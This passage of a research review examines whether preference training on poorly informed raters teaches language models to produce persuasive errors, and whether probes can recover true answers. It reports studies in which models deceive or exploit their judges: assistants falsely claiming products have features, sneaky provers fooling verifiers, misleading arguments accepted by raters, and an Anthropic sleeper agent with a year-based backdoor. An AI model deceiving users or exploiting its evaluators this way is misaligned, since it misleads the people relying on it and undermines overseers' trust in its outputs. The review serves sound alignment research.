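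They traced the problem to the training code, which cut each QuALITY story to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. Llama 2 can take in 4,096 tokens, which is too few for the full stories but more than eight times the limit used. GPT-4o compared the cut and full versions and judged that 86 to 88% of the cut ones lacked the information needed to settle the question. In most cases, then, the policy could only guess an answer and argue for it.

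The reward models had even less information. During training they received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The first reward model had also learned from examples without the story. Such a model can sometimes detect an implausible option or an incoherent argument, but it has no way to check whether a quotation is real and so can't penalise a convincing fake.

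Chandna and colleagues first reran the reading experiment with the Arena-based reward model almost unchanged, and got the original pattern. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then made three changes:

- They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model.
- They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer texts.
- They rewrote the prompts, so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model had clearer instructions for judging it.

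In this repaired run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When the policy could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it, training on the reward made the policy more accurate.

Because they had changed several things at once, they also ran an ablation, which removes one change to measure its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement in the repaired run came from access to the story. But accuracy didn't fall as it had in the original setup.

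This second finding is a problem for both sides. It suggests that the original decline depended partly on an older model or on particular prompts, but the researchers did not test the two separately. It also conflicts with their statement that missing information entirely explains the failure, because the information was missing in the ablation and the failure, as they define it, did not occur.

That definition is also narrower than the original claim. Chandna and colleagues look for a reward that rises while accuracy falls, but Wen and colleagues mainly found that people accepted more of the wrong answers while accuracy hardly changed. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50% could still be writing more convincing arguments for its wrong answers, and only tests with human raters could show whether it is.

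Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. Their computing budget was tight (each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days), so they also didn't retrain with the reward model based on QuALITY verdicts, though it had the same flaw. They didn't rerun the programming experiment either. Truncation was milder there, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short and programs limited to 384 tokens. A length limit might reward dense code, which is harder to read, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

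### The original team's reply

The original researchers reply that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because they wanted to study what happens when supervision is poor. They hid the story from the reward model because real raters can't check a long document for every answer. Earlier experiments on debate had also withheld the text from the judge. They add that popular training software commonly truncates its inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They still regard the deception of human raters as unintended, because they never prompted the policy to deceive anyone or directly rewarded it for doing so.

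The point about intention is fair, since nobody designed the reward to produce invented statistics, and a reward with a weakness is different from an instruction to lie. The argument about supervision is also partly reasonable, since developers do sometimes rely on people who haven't read the source. But the debate experiments gave judges help that this reward model lacked, such as an opposing argument or a tool for checking quotations. The human raters in Wen and colleagues' own study also had some access to the source, because they could see the story for three minutes.

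The reply is weakest on why the policy was not given the full story. Hurried raters are a realistic problem, but that does not justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer the question. The paper described its method as standard RLHF and mentioned neither the truncation nor the reward model's lack of access to the story. A reader would have assumed that the policy could have answered truthfully and learned to do something else, but on most of the reading questions it could not have known the correct answer.

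### What the experiment still supports

There are two questions to answer separately: whether optimising a policy against an uninformed judge can produce errors that persuade people, and whether ordinary RLHF does this.

The evidence for the first claim holds up quite well against the criticism. The verdicts came from real people, who accepted many more wrong answers after the policy was trained. These raters also had information that the reward model lacked, so the arguments were optimised for a less informed judge than the people they persuaded. The control also supports the claim if, as seems likely, it used the same shortened stories. In that case, missing information alone did not make the policy's errors so persuasive, and the reward for sounding right was also needed.

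The second claim is unproven. For the reading task, the repaired run suggests that a more normal setup would mostly teach the policy to answer correctly. The programming result has fewer technical problems, but its reward came from a two-test check instead of a reward model, so it resembles testing code too lightly more than training on human preferences.

Persuasive errors might still have increased in the repaired run, since 28% of the answers were still wrong and no human evaluators saw them. The earlier formula gives an idea of how much this could matter if the false positive rate rose as it did in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%.

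| | Wrong and accepted before training | Wrong and accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original run, accuracy about 52% → 50% | 22% of all answers | 35% |
| Repaired run, accuracy 49% → 72% | 24% | 20% |

Even with this pessimistic assumption, raters would accept fewer wrong answers after the repaired training. The false positive rate would have to exceed 85% for that number to grow. Each remaining wrong answer would still be harder to catch, so a user who relied on noticing mistakes could be worse off on those questions.

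Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. But they question how strong the incentive is when developers train on the judgements of paid annotators.

### When the policy knows the answer

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of shopping advice, avoids the main flaw in the reading experiment. The assistants trained in the study could always see a table with the features and prices of three products, while the simulated customer could not and had to ask. The assistants therefore had the information they needed to tell the truth, except where the table left a feature unspecified.

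Llama 3.1 70B played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, choosing the one with better service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training. As training went on, they measured how satisfied the customer was at the end of the conversation and how well the purchase turned out. A product that lacked the feature the customer needed scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, with the cheapest suitable product scoring 1.

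As training on immediate satisfaction continued, Llama 2 7B's ratings rose and its customers' results got worse, until their average result fell below zero, meaning they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the three televisions had it when none did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that ratings rose and language became more misleading after RLHF.

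Liang and colleagues then had the judge compare the conversations only after a simulation had shown it at least part of how the purchase turned out. The assistant trained on these later judgments admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution, and both satisfaction and results improved. In an online study with real people, assistants trained this way also led to better purchases and higher satisfaction.

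These results support the claim about uninformed judges. Missing information doesn't explain the policy's false statements, because the relevant facts were in its prompt. The results are weaker evidence about human approval, because a language model supplied all of the training feedback and people were involved only at the end. The task also differs from answering a chemistry question, since a customer eventually discovers that the television lacks 8K resolution, whereas someone who accepts a wrong answer about acids may never find out.

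### Answers trained only to be correct

Rewarding correctness removes the incentive to persuade, but it doesn't guarantee that people can check the result. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only when the final answer was right. It became very good at the problems, but its written solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

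The researchers showed contractors solutions from different stages of training and gave them 45 seconds to decide whether each one was correct. The contractors could reliably judge solutions from before training. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from after training, particularly for problems that the model did not reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

This agrees with Wen and colleagues' control, in which the reading policy trained on correctness wrote poor arguments and left its raters unsure. The reward didn't depend on the explanation in either case, so training didn't reward clarity. But confusing raters is a different problem from misleading them, because raters who can't follow a solution can refuse to approve it, and a developer who sees many "not sure" verdicts knows that something needs attention.

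To address this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the solver, which they call the prover, alongside a much smaller model called the verifier. The verifier predicts whether a solution is correct. The prover earns reward in its helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier rates as correct, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as correct. The verifier then trains on the new solutions, and the process repeats.

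Over several rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and more of them were correct. A model trained for correctness alone was still correct more often, and the researchers call this gap the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions to be easier to check. It reports no loss of accuracy but does not measure the benefit with human raters.

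The sneaky solutions are more relevant to persuasion. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound with a small flaw, such as mistranslating the problem's words into an equation, and contractors caught fewer of them. So errors optimised to fool a small model also became harder for people to detect. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires the same kind of transfer, from an automatic judge to human raters. But Kirchner and colleagues say the human test of sneaky solutions was a pilot with design flaws, and the prover was deliberately rewarded for being wrong.

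The researchers also trained provers on the verifier's approval alone, with no reward for being right or wrong. This is the closest match to approval training, and the result depended heavily on the quality of the verifier. They counted an attack as successful when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round of the verifier's training. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. No people judged these solutions, so the experiment measures how easily a prover can exploit a model verifier, not how convincing its solutions would be to a human.

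Carro and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Wells and co-workers. In that study, reinforcement learning with a weaker model as judge made debaters more accurate in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Training on changes of mind

Researchers can also reward persuasion itself and measure the effect on accuracy. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Almost 77,000 British adults reported their opinions before and after talking with language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues.

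The team trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. In later conversations, they used it for best-of-N sampling, choosing the highest-scoring of at least 12 drafts at every turn. This increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points on two open Llama models. With the smaller one, the shift rose from about 6 points to about 9. On commercial models that developers had already trained heavily, the gain averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

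The team then checked all 466,769 factual claims in the conversations. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Much of the persuasion seemed to come from the quantity of information, and selection by the reward model added about one checkable claim per conversation on the open models. More claims create more chances for error, and a person can check few of them in a conversation of about nine minutes.

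The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, that were equal in scale but had different post-training. The later version shifted opinions by 11.8 points and the earlier one by 8.6. Ordinary development can therefore change a model's persuasiveness by more than the 1.6 points that the study associates with ten times as much computing power. OpenAI has not published enough about the two versions to show whether preference training caused the difference.

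Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found no persuasive benefit from preference training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model first on conspiracy websites, so that it would stop refusing to persuade, and then on persuasive arguments. They trained a final version further on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other. Each of 835 Americans then read texts on political issues, ten in all, from one of the three models, GPT-4 or a neutral source. Training on persuasive arguments produced a modest gain over the conspiracy stage (0.30 standard deviations), but the preference pairs added almost nothing (0.03).

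The two studies seem to disagree, since in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment the reward model made replies more persuasive and imitating persuasive conversations did not. The difference may come from the methods. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model chose among new replies to a particular person, while Dalmiere and colleagues' model learned from a fixed set of arguments that it had largely seen in the previous training stage. The smaller study may also have been too insensitive to detect modest differences in persuasion, since GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral text.

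Both studies measured opinions on political issues, which have no agreed correct answer. They show that a reward for changing minds can reduce accuracy in some conditions and achieve little in others. They don't show how often people would accept a wrong answer to a question that experts have settled.

### Raters who lack expertise

Whichever of the two reading experiments we trust, its results don't apply directly to expert questions, because Wen and colleagues' raters lacked time rather than the expertise that GPQA's non-experts lacked.

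In the flawed reading experiment, the reward model had no access to the story, but it may already have learned the chemistry behind an expert question. Its rewards could therefore be more accurate than lay raters' verdicts. But lay raters have no text in which to check an invented fact about a reaction, so they may be easier to mislead than raters who had three minutes with the story.

No published study appears to have trained a policy on lay people's approval of answers to expert-level questions and then measured those people's false positive rate. The nearest evidence comes from models instructed to argue for a particular answer. It shows what people will accept from a persuasive model, but not that preference training would make a model persuasive.

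For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, aiming for ones that people often miss. A group of 90 students averaged 47%. Only 19% were right on the hardest question, about a canoe, which suggests a shared error, since guessing would give about 50%. In the main experiments, people answered all the questions, discussed five of them with a model for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

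| How often the model persuaded people | Model that had always argued for the right answer | Model that had always argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people soon stopped trusting a model that was always wrong, but they did not stop without it. The wrong model's apparent advantage in the second row was not significant. Raters in preference training also usually get no feedback, so years of rating may do little to make them harder to fool.

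Jones and colleagues also found that, on average, models arguing for the right answer were more persuasive than those arguing for a wrong one only with people who had been very confident in their first answer. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion. If being right helps as little when raters compare two well-argued answers, their votes on unfamiliar questions will contain little information about which answer is right, and a reward model will have more to learn from the style of the arguments than from their content.

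A model may mislead people more than a human instructed to deceive them does. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people taking a quiz alone answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when another person argued for wrong answers, and to 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

Raters may also fail to notice when an assistant has left them with a false belief. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 novices in machine learning to repair faulty models with help from two chatbots. Both used GPT-4.1, but one had instructions to go along with the user's misconceptions, while the other corrected them. People corrected fewer of their misconceptions with the agreeable chatbot and built worse models. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% reported no difference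 between them. Those ratings would have given a reward model no basis for favouring the chatbot that corrected people.

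## Does a model that gives the approved answer still represent the true one?

Suppose a model answers "hydrochloric" before preference training and "hydrofluoric" afterwards. Training may have changed what the network computes about acids, so that it no longer works out the right answer. Developers would then have to teach it the chemistry again. But the user would see the same word if the network still worked out the right answer and then wrote the one that raters approve. In that case, developers could try to recover the right answer from the model's internal states.

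Rewording a question can show that a model still represents the true answer, but it can't show that the model has lost it. If the model answers "hydrochloric" when the prompt asks what a chemist would say, the information has survived in some form. If it answers "hydrofluoric" to every rewording, it may have lost the chemistry, or it may have learned to give the approved answer however the user asks. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers with measurements of its output probabilities or internal states.

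### Belief and assertion in *Machine Bullshit*

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech made without regard for its truth. *Machine Bullshit* tries to measure this disregard in shopping assistants that Liang and colleagues had trained on customers' immediate satisfaction. For each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers made three versions of a product table that only the assistant can see. The cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted in one version, lacked it in another, and had no entry for it in the third.

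A second language model measured assertion by classifying the assistant's claim about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. The table gives the share of Llama 3 8B's claims that were positive.

| What the assistant's table shows | Claims the feature, before RLHF | Claims the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

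To measure belief, the researchers asked the assistant whether the product had the feature, told it to reply with 1 for yes or 2 for no, and recorded the probability it gave to each digit. Let $p$ be the probability of "yes" and let $y$ be 1 if the assistant claimed the feature and 0 if it did not. The Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

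where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average beliefs behind positive and negative claims, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of positive claims. The quantity $r$ is an ordinary correlation. The index is near 0 if claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 if the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because its claims depend on its beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do.

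After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The paper concludes that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it.

The index alone can't establish this, because the correlation can fall when either the claims or the beliefs change. If the assistant's beliefs stayed perfectly accurate, and equal numbers of products had and lacked the feature, the percentages in the table would give a correlation of 0.76 before training and 0.40 after, so the index would rise from 0.24 to 0.60. The change in claims is therefore large enough to explain the result. But the index would also rise if the claims stayed the same and the answers to the belief question became noisier. The paper has some further evidence for its interpretation, because after RLHF the assistant claimed features much more often even when it gave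 "yes" a low probability. Comparing those probabilities with the product tables, before and after training, would be a more direct test.

The measure of belief is also an output of the trained network. Preference training can alter the model's answer to a bare multiple-choice question just as it can alter the sales talk. The experiment therefore shows only that the assistant tells a customer one thing and answers the multiple-choice question differently. That is still informative, since the correct information must be reaching at least one of its outputs.

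The bigger limitation for expert questions is that the facts were in the prompt. The assistant only had to read them from a table, which training cannot erase, whereas training could erase or distort what a network has learned about acids. So the experiment supports the idea that a model can represent the truth and say something else, but in a setting where the model was unlikely to lose the truth. The belief question also allowed only yes or no, and neither is right when the table has no entry. The paper acknowledges that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

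The same paper gives GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.952 and GPT-4o one of 0.987 on a different set of scenarios, but these high scores don't necessarily count against the models. The researchers kept only scenarios whose prompt stated something unfavourable, such as a fund's high risk, and checked whether the assistant disclosed it. An honest, well-informed model would believe and disclose the statement every time, so its index could also come out near 1 because there would be so little variation to correlate. The correlations printed beside the scores also don't fit the formula. A correlation of −0.48 should give an index of 0.52, whereas −0.048 would give 0.952, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

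### What a probe measures

A probe avoids relying on the model's answers. As a language model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Researchers choose the weights so that statements labelled true get high scores and statements labelled false get low ones, and then test the probe on new statements. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a statement lies along it.

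Truth directions exist, at least for simple facts. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), a paper on picking the best of a model's answers, cites earlier work that found a truth direction in several model families and across different subjects. It also cites a later finding that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as recalling different kinds of facts, but not between very different ones.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it when it writes. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence on both sides. Adjusting the activations along a truth direction nudges a model towards truthful answers, so the direction has some influence on behaviour. But a model's predictions sometimes disagree with what the probe finds, as we would expect if the model represented the right answer and gave another.

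### From 99.3% to near chance

*Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a probe for a model that Anthropic had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. To build the probe, researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in another, and recorded the model's activations at the end of each. The probe was just the difference between these two lists of numbers.

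It identified the prompts that would trigger bad code with an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen triggering prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wen and colleagues tried a similar method in their 2024 study of RLHF, in which raters accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. They replaced the simple difference with a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best result. The network worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own RLHF model it detected wrong answers barely better than chance.

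They take this as a sign that misleading behaviour from ordinary training may differ from misleading behaviour that researchers plant. That is plausible, but there are simpler explanations.

The model may not have represented the fact that its answers were wrong, and a probe cannot find information that the network never had. A sleeper agent's prompt always contains the year, so the information that determines its behaviour is available. But a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a faulty solution to a hard programming problem may not represent the fault internally. In the reading task, most of the shortened stories did not contain the answer.

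The two tests also need probes that detect different things. Anthropic's probe uses only the prompt, before the model has written any code, so it predicts whether the model is about to misbehave and can't detect errors in the code. The RLHF model had no hidden trigger for misbehavior. Finding its mistakes requires a probe for correctness, and a question about being a helpful AI is unlikely to produce one.

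The planted signal was also unusually strong. Most of 1,000 random directions worked poorly, but the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The method did not separate anything in an ordinary Claude 2 model without the backdoor. Anthropic's researchers suspect that inserting the backdoor may have created the strong signal, and they leave open whether a model that became deceptive without backdoor training would have a strong signal too.

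The failed probe is therefore weak evidence that RLHF erases correct answers. A fairer test would train the probe on labelled right and wrong answers to the same kind of question, use only questions the model could answer before RLHF, and compare the probe's accuracy before and after RLHF.

### Models that speak as Darwin

Experiments with role-play come closer to the acid question, because they vary what a speaker would endorse while the truth stays fixed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B speak as 15 characters, ten historical figures and five general types from past eras. For each character, they wrote false statements that the character would have believed and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have believed that light waves travel through a "luminiferous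 aether".

They scored the statements with a truth probe, on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. They also had the model assert each false belief, told it that many experts disagree, and recorded whether it maintained the claim.

| Training | Shift of the character's false beliefs towards "true" | Defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% |
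| Open Character Training, a longer procedure | +0.12 | 62% |

After the lighter training, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the probe's scores hardly changed. So a model can learn to assert a falsehood fluently while its internal representation of the statement changes little.

Heavier training, using Open Character Training, moved the probe's scores further. This method uses direct preference optimization, a standard preference-training algorithm, to favour replies in character over the model's usual replies, and then trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself. The experiment can't isolate how much the preference training contributed. Training on bad medical advice, which is known to cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects, raised the probe's scores for false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. Since both kinds of training moved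 the probe's scores, we can't assume that training changes only what a model says.

The probe is an imperfect measure of belief here. The characters' false beliefs already scored about 0.38 before the lighter training, well above the average for false statements, so the probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track coherence or likelihood.

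They also trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that the character would believe from those it would reject. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's (a cosine of −0.003, where 0 means no overlap). This suggests that a network can represent truth and endorsement separately, though two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly at right angles. Today's lay beliefs may also be harder to tell apart from facts than a Victorian naturalist's beliefs, which clearly belong to their period.

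### Labels that a pretrained model finds coherent

Training a truth probe normally requires labels, which developers lack when raters can't judge an answer. Jiaxin Wen, the lead author of the RLHF study, and other colleagues proposed that a pretrained model could supply the labels itself, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*).

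It takes a set of unlabelled claims and looks for true-or-false labels that fit together. For a labelled set $D$, with claims $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can predict each label after seeing all the other claims and their labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "true". The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without $I(D)$, the search could get a high score by giving every claim the same label.

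Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and removes any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the best.
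4. It accepts the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls, it may still accept, but with a probability that shrinks as the fall gets larger and as the search goes on.
5. It returns to step 2, and may revisit claims that it has already labelled.

The researchers then train or prompt a model with the finished labels and test it on new examples. They got the following results with Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained.

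| Task | With gold labels | With ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, on a topic with common misconceptions? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

A fourth task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies from the Alpaca collection. ICM's labels gave 68.0% on this task, and crowd workers' labels gave 65.5%.

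### What it means to beat lay raters

On Alpaca, the "correct" choice is the majority vote of four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted the majority's approval better than a model trained on individual votes. It removed some of the variation between raters, but if most of them shared a mistake, the test would count that mistake as correct.

The blog task has a factual answer because the bloggers reported their own gender. Five people who labelled the posts were right about 60% of the time on the test examples and 53.8% of the time on the 48 examples used as prompts, while the model reached about 80% with its own labels. The model evidently had information about writing style that the labellers lacked, and could use it without their labels. But 53.8% is barely better than chance, so the labellers seem more likely to have been guessing than acting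 on a strong shared belief. The comparison doesn't show what would happen if lay labels were systematically wrong.

TruthfulQA's questions target errors that people share, so it should help fill that gap, but ICM had some help from the gold labels on this task. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule required answers to the same question to receive the same predicted label if they had the same gold label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked false, so ICM had to label them either all true or all false. A model that recognised one obvious error would therefore label the others correctly too.

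Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much of the gain comes from showing a pretrained model what the task looks like. Prompts containing randomly labeled examples closed 53 to 93% of the gap between prompting with no examples and prompting with many gold-labeled ones. When they tried to run ICM themselves, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. Training on about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000 added roughly 10 points with gold labels, but the simple unsupervised methods they tested mostly gained nothing.

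These findings make ICM look less distinctive, but they are consistent with its premise that the pretrained model already has the information and only needs prompting to use it. ICM can't supply information the model lacks or identify an arbitrary preference. When the ICM team defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance.

They also trained a reward model on ICM's labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another reward model scored both assistants, so the comparison measures approval and doesn't show whether the first was more truthful.

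In every benchmark result in the table, ICM's labels came from a model that had not yet gone through preference training. These results can therefore show how much knowledge a model contains before that training, but not whether that knowledge remains afterwards. They also don't establish whether the labels follow the truth or something else that is just as coherent.

### When something stands out more than truth

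*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving the model a feature other than correctness to find. Llama 3.1 8B was shown two solutions to a school maths problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so the professor was right half of the time. Other versions added extra punctuation to one solution or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

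The methods included probes fitted without labels, by searching for a direction that gives contradictory statements opposite scores, and probes trained on an easy task with known answers. Instead of ICM, the researchers used bootstrapping, a related method that needs less compute. It feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples and repeats the process. In earlier tests, its labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

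| Feature added to the maths problems | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Accuracy understates the professor's influence, because a method that always followed the professor would still score 50%. If a method that would otherwise score 80% follows the professor on a share $s$ of the problems, its accuracy is $0.8(1-s) + 0.5s$. A fall of 10 points, to 70%, then means that it follows the professor on a third of the problems.

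Politics had a stronger effect. The researchers used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, each with one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political stance. When they prompted the model to identify the factually correct statements, every method except one group of combined probes gave labels that matched political stance better than the facts. This test is harder to interpret than the maths one, because a model with 8 billion parameters may lack the information to judge whether a particular politician's claim is accurate, and its labels could follow politics for that reason alone.

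In a further test, reported in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the opinions. Bootstrapping did well on the maths but, according to the team's summary, settled on a coherent point of view about the opinions, marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

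### Why popular belief is the hardest rival to rule out

On questions that lay raters get wrong, the feature most likely to be mistaken for truth is what people believe. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that could be confused with truth, but did not test them directly. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple unsupervised methods may fail where a consistent and prominent human belief is wrong.

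Labels based on popular belief would do well on both parts of ICM's score. Someone who thinks hydrofluoric acid is stronger than hydrochloric acid also thinks hydrochloric acid is the weaker one, so these labels don't contradict each other. They are also likely to be easy to predict, because such beliefs are common in the text models learn from. Labels that follow chemists' knowledge are consistent too, so the choice between the two sets depends on which has labels the model can more easily predict from one another, regardless of which set is true.

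The professor in the maths test was right no more often than a coin toss, so a method that followed his answers would fail any check against gold labels. But because popular belief is usually right, a method that followed it would score very well on an ordinary benchmark, as would a reward model that copies its raters. The method that followed popular belief would be the counterpart of the human simulator in the diamond thought experiment.

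Canavan and colleagues tried adding reliable labels for easy questions as one remedy, but it did not work reliably even against the features they planted. Such labels also cannot distinguish truth from popular belief, because they fit both equally well.

Preference training could worsen this problem by rewarding the model for predicting what people will approve, which would make their beliefs more prominent in its activations. None of these experiments measured that effect. Developers might also miss such a failure in practice, because they would use an unsupervised method in cases where they have no gold labels to check it against.

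## What can a gap in rater accuracy show about what a model's states are about?

Suppose researchers find a pattern in a network's activations that is strong when an answer is right and weak when it is wrong. Raters approve of most right answers, so on most questions the pattern also correlates with approval. It could therefore be about correctness or about approval. Philosophers of mind call what a state is about its "content", and they have worked on problems like this since the 1980s, mostly using animals as examples.

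Content differs from tracking because it allows for mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down a street and see it as a cat. The paper caused your state, but the state is about a cat, which is why it is wrong. Similarly, a state could be about truth and still be strong for "hydrofluoric acid is stronger", if the network has learned incorrect chemistry. So a state that tracks approval on the questions raters get wrong is not necessarily about approval.

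### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory of content is that a state is about whatever causes it. Dogs cause thoughts of dogs, but seeing a fox at dusk can cause the same thought. The simple theory then implies that the thought is about dogs or foxes, so someone who took the fox for a dog would be right. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a problem that any good theory of representation must address.

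Using correlations instead of causes to decide what a state is about does not help. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person whose glasses swap left and right, so that they reach left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so the correlation gives no reason to call those states wrong. A probe's accuracy has the same limitation. A state that is strong for true answers and for false answers that raters approve could be a sign of truth that is sometimes wrong, or an accurate sign of rater approval.

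The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* recounts Fodor's answer, which he published in 1987, refined in 1990 and called asymmetric dependence. On his account, foxes cause dog thoughts only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing these thoughts, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause them even if nobody ever mistook a fox for a dog again, so the thoughts are about dogs.

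Under Fodor's test, a language model's state is about truth if it responds to approved falsehoods only because they look true to the network, and about approval if it responds to true answers only because raters approve of them. Retraining the network on raters who make different errors would give some evidence, but the test concerns what the existing network would do, and retraining produces a different one.

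Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has solved the problem. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation in which three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University insisted that nobody had. The post's author thought that Fodor and his rivals had made important progress.

### What a state was selected to do

Those rivals, among them Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan, looked to a state's function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping is why hearts exist today. A heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. Teleosemantics, the family of theories built on this idea, treats a mistaken state as the same kind of failure. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, considers this explanation of error an advantage over other theories that try to explain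 content in natural terms.
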